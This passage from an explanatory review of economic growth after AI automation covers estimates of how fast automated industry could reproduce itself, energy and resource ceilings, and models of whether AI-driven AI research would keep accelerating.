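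The economy would take a very long time to reach these rates. If capital again starts at three years of output, with 25% saving, 5% depreciation, TFP growth of 1% and a land share of 5%, output grows about 4% a year just after full automation, 8% after 50 years and 11% after a century. Slow capital accumulation therefore limits growth more than land does over the first few generations. If machines also do the research, growth accelerates as it did in the farming economy, because an r of one third easily exceeds a land share of 5%.

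All of this assumes that land's share of income stays constant, which requires an elasticity of substitution of one between land and machines. If the elasticity is below one, land's share rises as machines multiply, and output approaches a ceiling that only resource-saving technology can raise. Trammell and Korinek do not expect this ceiling to matter soon. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, with no appreciable upward trend, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Technology can also greatly reduce the energy needed in some uses. By Nordhaus's rough calculation, the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of ten trillion since ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

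Faster growth makes shortages more likely, however. Researchers often find that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is well below one over short periods and higher over long ones, so an economy that doubled every year or two would have less time to adapt than one that doubled every 35 years. Even so, if r is one third and both production and research are automated, growth in Trammell and Korinek's model would keep accelerating until natural resources received about a third of all income, more than six times their present share.

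## How fast factories, robots and power plants could copy themselves

The previous section assumed values for the self-reproduction rate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates the rate from government data in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). An *industrial explosion* is a feedback loop in which automated factories build more automated factories. Binder assumes that AI and robots can already do every job and that all other technology stays fixed, then works out how fast the machines and buildings of US industry could multiply.

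### Machines that make machines

The calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The US tables for 2017 divide the economy into 398 sectors and give the steel, electricity and other materials that go into a dollar of each sector's output. Other official statistics give the equipment and buildings each sector needs per dollar of annual output, and how fast they wear out. Binder sets household consumption to zero, so that all output goes back into production, and looks for a mix of sectors that can all grow at the same rate:

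x = Mx + Dx + gCx

Here x lists the output of every sector, g is the growth rate, and M, D and C are tables from the official data. Mx is the materials that production uses up, Dx is the capital that replaces what wears out, and gCx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g, which is the self-reproduction rate.

Fast growth requires the right mix of industries as well as productive machines. In a toy economy with only steelworks and machine shops, each machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, each machine in a machine shop turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out annually. If there are 100 machines, the stock grows fastest when half are in each industry. The steelworks then make 500 tonnes of steel, which the shops turn into 50 new machines.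 Ten old machines wear out, so the stock grows 40% in a year. With 20 machines in the steelworks and 80 in the shops, there is only enough steel for 20 new machines, and the stock grows 10%.

Using the real tables, and assuming free labour and plants running their present hours, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year. Compounded continuously, this makes output 1.84 times as large after a year and doubles it in 14 months. The economy in the previous section whose capital was worth three years of output could grow only 28% a year with everything reinvested. Binder's figure is higher largely because his economy stops building things that don't help it grow, such as houses and shops. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction rises from 5% to 20%, most of it industrial buildings.

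The result extends beyond the United States. Coarser tables for 16 industrial economies, including the US, give values from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54.

### What each cost takes away

Free labour is unrealistic, since robots and computers cost money. The table adds this and other costs one at a time. "Emergency use" means that plants run day and night, as in wartime, stopping only for maintenance. The last column assumes no stops at all, which is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between emergency use and this maximum.

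| Costs included so far | Present plant use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and compute | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
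| Some output consumed | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

*Growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.*

Robots make little difference at the prices Binder assumes. A humanoid robot contains much the same parts as a car, and Binder assumes that its body would cost $30,000 in mass production. If it works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year, which covers the price of the body in six weeks. The robot's computing happens in a data centre, and Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, though the true figure could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower. On that assumption, one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers and would cost $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply.

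Higher prices for robots and chips would matter more. In the original calculation, a tenfold rise in their cost cuts the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. But in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a later article for general readers, Binder writes that such a rise would not significantly affect growth.

Construction lags matter more as growth gets faster. If the economy doubles every 10 months, materials that sit for two years in an unfinished factory miss more than two doublings. Suppose that capital could grow at rate a with no lag, but every new machine takes τ years to enter service. The growth rate g then satisfies

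g = a·e^(−gτ)

With a = 0.79 and a lag of half a year, g is 0.59. With a two-year lag, g is 0.37, and doubling a would raise it only to 0.54. Better machines are therefore of limited use when building is slow, unless people also learn to build faster.

Binder assumes lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build, but builders add materials gradually, so the materials wait on average about half the construction time before the factory is finished. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The assumed lags are therefore optimistic by present standards but not far from what builders have achieved.

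Saving has the largest effect. The last row uses a standard model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. Because returns are so high, they reinvest somewhat more than half of the output that remains after replacing worn-out capital. Americans today consume about four fifths of what they produce. If people reinvested only a fifth of output, and 8% of capital wore out each year, the formula sA − δ from the previous section would give about 0.05 instead of the 0.59 in the table. Full automation would then roughly double or triple today's growth rate instead of multiplying it by thirty.

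Binder argues that competition would keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the other's output after two years. A government that feared its rival would have a strong reason to restrain consumption. The argument is plausible, but it makes the growth rate depend on politics, which we cannot predict from the input-output tables.

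### Ore and fuel

To allow for depletion, Binder raises the amount of capital that mining and drilling need per unit of output. Realistic increases in the cost of metals lower growth by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy and iron, which the machines need most, is plentiful. The copper content of mined ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and halving it again would mean processing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Copper gets much harder to extract below about 0.1%, where its atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring.

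Oil is a tighter limit. People have extracted about half of the oil recoverable with present technology, and Binder estimates that a third of it went into building today's capital stock. Enough remains to build a second stock of the same size, but not to build an economy five times as large with the same methods. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

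An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because clean power plants need more capital. With robots and compute paid for, emergency use of plants and costs projected for 2030, the growth rates are:

| Power supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
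| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 18 months |

The solar figure is too high because four hours of storage cannot power a grid overnight, as Binder concedes. None of these rates includes construction lags or consumption.

Binder's main results allow for both worse ore and the switch to clean power by doubling the capital needed for mining and drilling. This gives a growth rate of 0.70, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 in the direct calculation. If lags and consumption reduce the nuclear figure in the same proportion as they reduce 0.70, growth falls to about 0.23, or about 26% a year, and output doubles every three years. That is slightly below the threshold for explosive growth. With present technology, a fully automated economy that ran on clean power and let people consume part of the output might therefore be near the threshold.

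### Getting from shops to machine shops

All of these rates are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries. Suppose the toy economy instead starts with 20 machines in the steelworks and 80 in the shops, and no machine can move. If every new machine goes to the steelworks at first, the number of machines grows 10% in the first year, 25% in the second and 40% from the third.

Part 2 of Binder's series does the same for the US economy, using 71 sectors. A hypothetical planner chooses where to invest, but cannot let anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Output of metals and machinery doubles within months, because so little of today's economy makes them. Energy expands the most slowly of the sectors essential for growth, and Binder uses it as a rough measure of the whole economy's size.

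| Investment and lags, at emergency use | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on investment, no lag | 2.4 years | 1.4 years more |
| Half of output invested, half-year lag | 4.3 years | 2.3 years more |
| 30% invested, one-year lag | 6.7 years | more than 3 years more |

Tearing down houses and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. Slow investment at first is also less of a problem than it seems, because a fully automated sector can grow exponentially from a tiny start. In a simpler version of the model, such a sector doubles the economy in about 12 years while receiving only 0.1% of output each year.

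The planner knows the whole future and makes no mistakes. Real investors would not know how long the boom would last, and would be competing for the same scarce machine tools. The timeline starts when machines can already do every job, not today. However, firms might have shifted toward building robots and power plants well before then.

### Three stages, and growth that speeds up

Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates similar speeds using rougher methods. It divides the process into three stages: people working under AI direction, factories that need no people, and very small machines.

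In the first stage, AI systems watch workers through cameras and tell them what to do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better-run firms could triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. These factors probably overlap, since the best firms do well partly because they have the best workers. Workers also need machines, and in the production function from the first section, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by only about half.

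One of their estimates for automated factories divides the value of US manufacturing capital by the value that manufacturing adds each year. This gives a doubling time of about two years, which they shorten to a year or less because AI systems would run the factories day and night and manage them better. The other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. But new robots need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, so this estimate also comes to about a year. These two estimates and Binder's all rely on the cost of present-day capital, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled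 about every two years.

Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so growth is explosive but only exponential. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as robots get cheaper to make. They estimate from past cost declines in other industries that the number of robots must double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the growth rate rises with the cube root of the number of robots, so p is 4/3 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Starting from a one-year doubling time, the equation would then give an infinite number of robots in a little over four years, so some limit would have to slow growth before then.

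That rate of improvement is uncertain. The figure of three doublings for the whole economy comes from data on research effort, not production. It applies to robots only if research effort grows as fast as the number of robots. That might happen if AI systems did the research, but building more factories would not be enough.

The final stage relies on small things being faster to build. An engineer commenting on Part 3 of Binder's series points out that most industrial processes run about five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size, and estimates that a miniature machine economy could double in five weeks. Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. These animals show that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly. But a rat eats food that other organisms have made and cannot build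 a power station, so the comparison provides little evidence about how soon engineers could match that speed.

### Energy payback as a speed limit

Part 4 of Binder's series looks for a limit on growth that holds even with much better technology. The *energy payback time* of a power system is how long it takes to produce as much energy as its construction used. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is 10 days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than 10% per day, so it would take at least a week to double, even if nothing else used any energy.

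Today's solar technology has an energy payback time of 1.6 years when Binder includes the energy used throughout the supply chain, which limits the growth rate to 0.64 a year. Most of this energy goes into making panels that last for decades, which is a waste if the economy doubles every few months, so Binder designs a system that lasts one year. Its panels are thin plastic films stapled to the ground, with light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry power 1,000 km.

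This system generates as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and including them raises the shortest possible doubling time to 13 days. Construction and processing lags raise it to 16 days. The shortest possible doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across four designs, with or without storage and long power lines, even if materials wait up to 12 days at every step of the supply chain.

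This speed is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and it assumes a design that nobody has built. The best light-absorbing layers are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested a key battery catalyst for hundreds of hours rather than a year. In the input-output model, even free energy raises maximum growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then hold growth back. Binder thinks robots and chips could be slower still because of their long supply chains.

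### Would the output have buyers, and would the tables still hold?

A common objection is that people would not want a new car every other day. Binder replies that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a good answer for the first three or four doublings. After that, people would need another reason to keep expanding production, such as military rivalry or new products they want as much as they once wanted cars. Demand would also affect how fast gross domestic product (GDP) grows. Binder measures physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP. If machines became very cheap while people spent most of their income on things machines could not produce more of, GDP would grow far more slowly than the number of machines.

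Input-output tables for 2017 also probably do not describe an economy in which machinery has 16 times its present share of output. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy warns that a growth model's simplifications may stop being harmless when the model is used outside the conditions it was designed for. Input-output tables have worked well for smaller changes. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed them, used them to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, but the mix of industries changed little over those five years.

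Binder argues that firms would speed up growth by changing their methods. In Part 3, firms drop offices and other things that only human workers need, replace durable equipment with cheaper, shorter-lived versions, and bring back older methods that used more labour and less machinery. With free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Together these changes give a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. It is convincing that such changes would speed up growth, since firms chose today's methods to save labour, but the estimated size of the effect is less convincing because no firm has ever faced such a large fall in the cost of labour.

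Some industries could still expand much more slowly than the average. Chip factories are the usual candidate, as they take years to build and depend on a few specialised suppliers. Binder thinks chips are too small a part of total capital to hold the economy back, but acknowledges that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. This is a real weakness because the data on capital cover only about 70 industries, so the calculation uses the same capital per dollar of output for a chip factory as for its broader industry. The tables also leave out the skill and experience a new supplier must acquire, although AI systems that already had that knowledge could copy it easily.

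The calculation also largely omits land, permits and pollution. It counts only equipment and structures as capital, so it treats land as free, and Part 3 assumes that permits take no time. Outright refusal matters more than slow approval, which may matter less than it appears because firms can apply long before they commit any materials. Binder argues that if one state or country bans automated factories, another will allow them and grow rich. This argument holds for local objections to noise or land use, because builders can go elsewhere, but it is weaker for pollution that crosses borders, which gives other countries a reason to intervene.

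None of these replies settles how likely an industrial explosion is. A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an explosion is possible but offer very little evidence about its likelihood. That seems right. The tables make it hard to deny that machines could multiply quickly if they could do all the work, but they don't show when machines will be able to, or whether people would let them.

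### How many doublings are left

Energy use on Earth has a surprisingly low ceiling. People use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. Covering all land with panels like Binder's would supply about 6,000 terawatts, and about 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet.

Nuclear plants, or satellites that beam down solar power, could in principle supply more energy than solar panels on land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Releasing heat equal to 1% of that would add about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, around three fifths of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and would warm the climate by nearly 2 °C. Solar panels on the ground add less heat because the land would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

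| Ceiling | Power in terawatts | Doublings from today | Years if power doubles every year | Years if it doubles every 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heat warms the Earth by nearly 2 °C | 1,200 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 6,000 | 8.4 | 8 | 18 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 200,000 | 13.4 | 13 | 29 |

The number of doublings is the base-two logarithm of the ceiling divided by 18, so large errors in the ceiling hardly change it. If the true ceiling were ten times higher, that would add only 3.3 doublings.

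This also limits how far growth can accelerate. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that robots could multiply a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, before they ran out of energy, and that the doubling time would by then have fallen to hours. Robots have that many doublings left only because there are so few of them now. The power plants and factories that support them can double far fewer times. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the whole industrial system, and the system stops growing when solar panels cover the land, the doubling time falls from a year to about seven weeks.

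Output can keep growing after energy use stops growing, if people get more from each unit of energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the theoretical minimum, so efficiency gains could at most roughly double the metal they make per unit of energy. Computing could improve much more. Once those gains ran out, a larger physical economy would need energy from beyond the Earth.

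## Whether AI research done by AI would keep speeding up

Robots and power plants take months to build, but copying an AI system takes minutes if there are spare computers to run it. A feedback loop within AI research could therefore be much faster than one that depends on factories, and it could start before machines can do physical work.

The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would build a better successor, which would do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues argue that this may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If each new system is twice as good at research as the one before, but producing its successor takes three times as much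 research, progress slows.

Much of the recent work is about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better algorithms alone, while the number of human researchers and compute (the computing capacity for training and running AI systems) stay fixed. In reality, compute would probably keep growing, but holding it fixed shows whether AI research could keep speeding up without waiting for new chips.

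### Three rounds of self-improvement

Suppose AI systems do all the research. Let C be the compute that runs them and A their efficiency, meaning how much research each unit of compute gets done. Research effort R is then C·A, and the equation for new ideas becomes

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, the growth exponent is again 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates exactly when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed one.

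Each round doubles efficiency and the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, or 2.7 times if r is 0.7 and 1.7 times if r is 1.3. The table starts with 100 AI researchers who need 30 days for the first doubling, and assumes they never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

| Round | AI researchers | Researcher-days needed, r = 0.7 | Time taken | Researcher-days needed, r = 1.3 | Time taken |
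|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 30 days | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 2 | 200 | 8,100 | 40 days | 5,100 | 26 days |
| 3 | 400 | 21,700 | 54 days | 8,700 | 22 days |

Each round takes 35% longer than the one before if r = 0.7, and 15% less time if r = 1.3. In the second case, if that pattern continued forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into about 200 days.

Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. With r = 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months and make AI 32 times as efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) covers a nearly identical case and compares it, very roughly, to the progress that leading AI systems were then making in a year from software, chips and spending combined.

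The starting speed of fully automated AI research is a guess. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because the chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to do all AI research may need a lot of computing. If one of them needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

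The equation also includes the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord therefore treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could work on raising their own intelligence as well as lowering their running costs.

### What past software progress implies about r

People did nearly all AI research until recently, so researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while cumulative effort doubles once, r is two. The table combines estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought and Tadepalli, 2026), many of them from the research group Epoch AI.

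| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.3–1.4 | 0.7–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training data needed) | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |

The estimate of r for language models, the most relevant case, is comfortably above one. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why these estimates are fragile. For chess, research effort could mean the few people who work on the best engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. When a field is young, the smaller group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and a faster-growing input means a lower r. The compute available for experiments was also growing, and crediting researchers with what the extra compute achieved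 makes r look too high.

Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. In those cases, an estimate of r depends more on the equation than on the data.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Forethought, 2025) adjusts the estimates of r in both directions. Most of the estimates measure only the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so they miss new abilities, which might double r. Improvements in how people use a trained model multiply the gains from better training and might double r again, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. The paper then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed compute, since past researchers kept getting bigger computers for testing new ideas. All of these adjustments are judgement calls. Because the final range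 includes values above and below one, the threshold for acceleration, the paper puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, with higher chances for loops that include chips.

### More AI researchers, or more capable ones

In the equation so far, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

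If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute. At 90% of tasks, the limit is more than 350-fold. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks and cannot supply more AI researchers. Acceleration therefore requires the returns to research to exceed one for capability and efficiency separately.

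Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The usual ratio, the logarithm of the first number divided by the logarithm of the second, gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures on software and research tasks. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. Together these figures give capability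 returns of 3.45.

To allow for errors in the inputs, Tadepalli drew all of them at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Draws in which it exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the draws where efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth.

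Efficiency growth is also what researchers know least about. Tadepalli averages four estimates. One, based on the falling price of running openly available models, is that efficiency more than triples each year, which on its own would put the returns at about 1.4. Another comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help more as models get bigger. The gains that did not depend on size were only about 9% a year, which would put the returns at about 0.1. If compute stopped growing, the lower figure might be closer to the truth.

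Another weakness is that the capability estimate depends on how common very long tasks are, but only 15 of the tasks with measured lengths took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Research projects can last months. Tadepalli's lowest figure for the spread of task lengths would cut capability returns to about 1.4 if nothing else changed, so this weakness alone does not overturn the result.

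### Experiments need compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing one small cluster of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on compute, the elasticity is above one, meaning they found it fairly easy to use compute in place of people. The estimate was 2.58, which would let AI researchers make up for scarce compute.

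But new ideas may need testing on models nearly as large as the best existing ones. If so, progress depends on the number of such experiments rather than the total amount of compute, and each experiment has required more compute as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of these experiments, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this one is within the margin of error of zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. More efficient algorithms would not make more experiments possible, because the largest models would use the same algorithms and grow too, so the test models would also have to be larger.

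So the same companies' data imply that compute is either hardly an obstacle or a decisive one, depending on the way of counting, and the data can't show which way is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always the same multiple of training compute. This comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

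Forethought lists several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also try ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing research could check every design for bugs, stop failing experiments early, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

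These workarounds would probably raise the output of a fixed number of chips substantially. It is less clear that they would keep raising it at an accelerating rate, because a laboratory can remove the bugs from its experiments only once. Extrapolating from small experiments also fails for ideas that work only at large scale, which appear to have been the most valuable, judging by Gundlach's figures.

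### Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

The economist Benjamin Jones studies a similar bottleneck for research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, machines of all kinds, from computers to microscopes, account for about a third of research spending, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is ½. Even if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would be only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest.

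This ceiling rises quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research could go up to 4 times as fast. The limit would be 9 times if they took over half of those tasks, and 225 times if they took over 90%. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, even if it is infinitely good at them.

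The elasticity of ½ comes partly from an earlier study of how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The abilities of machines and people might combine differently. Still, Jones gives a good example of how a field can speed up far less than one of its tasks. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime to invert by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything like that factor.

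These ceilings apply to a fixed division of tasks, so they do not rule out acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling keeps rising as AI takes over more tasks, and acceleration depends on whether it rises fast enough. Benjamin Jones expects the ceiling to matter much less in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics. AI research falls somewhere in between because it is mostly thinking and programming but also depends on large experiments.

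### Why a singularity needs ever shorter generations

In all of these equations, each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, an AI system has to finish training before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time one cycle of this feedback takes the *generation time*, and shows that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

If each generation of AI takes three months, only four generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to AI's abilities, so those abilities can't become infinite in finite time. Growth can still be super-exponential, because each generation can improve on the last by a larger factor than the previous one did.

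A singularity requires infinitely many generations of AI to fit into a finite period, so the time each generation takes must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generations take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, they all fit into two years, and there would be a singularity even if each brought only the same small gain. Times of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on shrink too slowly. Their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however much each generation gains.

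Training the most powerful models can take months, but Forethought points out that it could become faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system. Repeating this would keep shortening each cycle of AI improvement.

Ord doubts that the loops in which AI improves AI could keep getting shorter indefinitely. Some take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, but they change so little of the system that they would soon run out of improvements. If useful loops have a minimum length and each brings a similar percentage gain, growth would speed up as AI took over from people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off as AI approached some limit on what it can do.

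The r = 1.3 column in the earlier table is therefore a poor guide to what happens near day 200, but the first few rounds are no slower. Ord also notes that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year, even if progress never accelerated again.

It would be hard to tell from early measurements which path AI was on. If some measure of ability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be super-exponential, but continuing the pattern would never produce a singularity. How fast growth appears also depends on the measure. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so steady gains in rating points are exponential gains in strength. METR's time horizon could become infinite without anything dramatic happening, since that would only mean an AI system no longer made mistakes on the kind of task being measured.

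### How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI labs report that AI is already speeding up their research. But Tadepalli notes that each lab publishes different statistics, and that it is unclear whether these are the right ones for predicting acceleration. Anthropic, for example, has divided its work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. It publishes only the totals, so outsiders cannot see which tasks AI has yet to automate.

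A large speed-up on one task can mean a much smaller speed-up in research overall. In early 2025, several AI researchers told Forethought that a coding assistant had roughly doubled their productivity while programming. If programming took half of a researcher's time, that would raise total output by only a third. Speed-ups are also hard to measure in careful trials. METR ran a study of 57 software developers in late 2025, but said that the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their reports of time spent were unreliable.

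Cunningham and colleagues try to compare the reported speed-ups with those needed for AI research to keep accelerating. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their calculation, acceleration can sustain itself if each one-point rise in the score makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of their own productivity imply a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs largely on their own.

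Over ten points, gains of 9% per point multiply research productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% would multiply it by 4. So as of September 2026, AI was speeding up research substantially, but by this estimate not enough for the loop to sustain itself. The estimate is rough and relies on engineers' own reports. The return per point has also been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold soon, even though the average return since coding agents appeared is well below it.

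Crossing this threshold might speed up progress in only some of AI's abilities. The loop needs AI to get better at finding improvements to algorithms, which computers can often test automatically. Cunningham and colleagues call such abilities *narrow*, as opposed to the *broad* abilities that most of the economy would pay for. AI could therefore get better at AI research rapidly while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grew much more slowly.

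## From faster AI research to faster growth of the whole economy

Faster AI research speeds up economic growth only if better AI also raises the output of hospitals, builders and the rest of the economy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would solve the remaining problems in automating everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) examined that claim with a growth model in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*

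In the simplest version of the model, output is proportional to A^γ, where A is the level of AI technology and γ measures how strongly output responds to it. If γ is constant and above zero, a singularity in AI brings a singularity in output on the same date, however small γ is. Before that date, though, a small γ makes output grow much more slowly than AI improves. With γ = 0.1, AI has to improve about a thousandfold to double output.

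The abilities useful to the wider economy could also respond less to gains in algorithmic efficiency as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues model this with a term they call a *superelasticity*. Suppose the growth exponent for the efficiency of AI algorithms is 1.2, so that efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% gain in efficiency makes these broad abilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains. The sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below one, so growth in the broad abilities slows even while AI research speeds up. This could happen if AI needed data about, say, nursing or plumbing that better algorithms could not supply.

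### Better technology and more money

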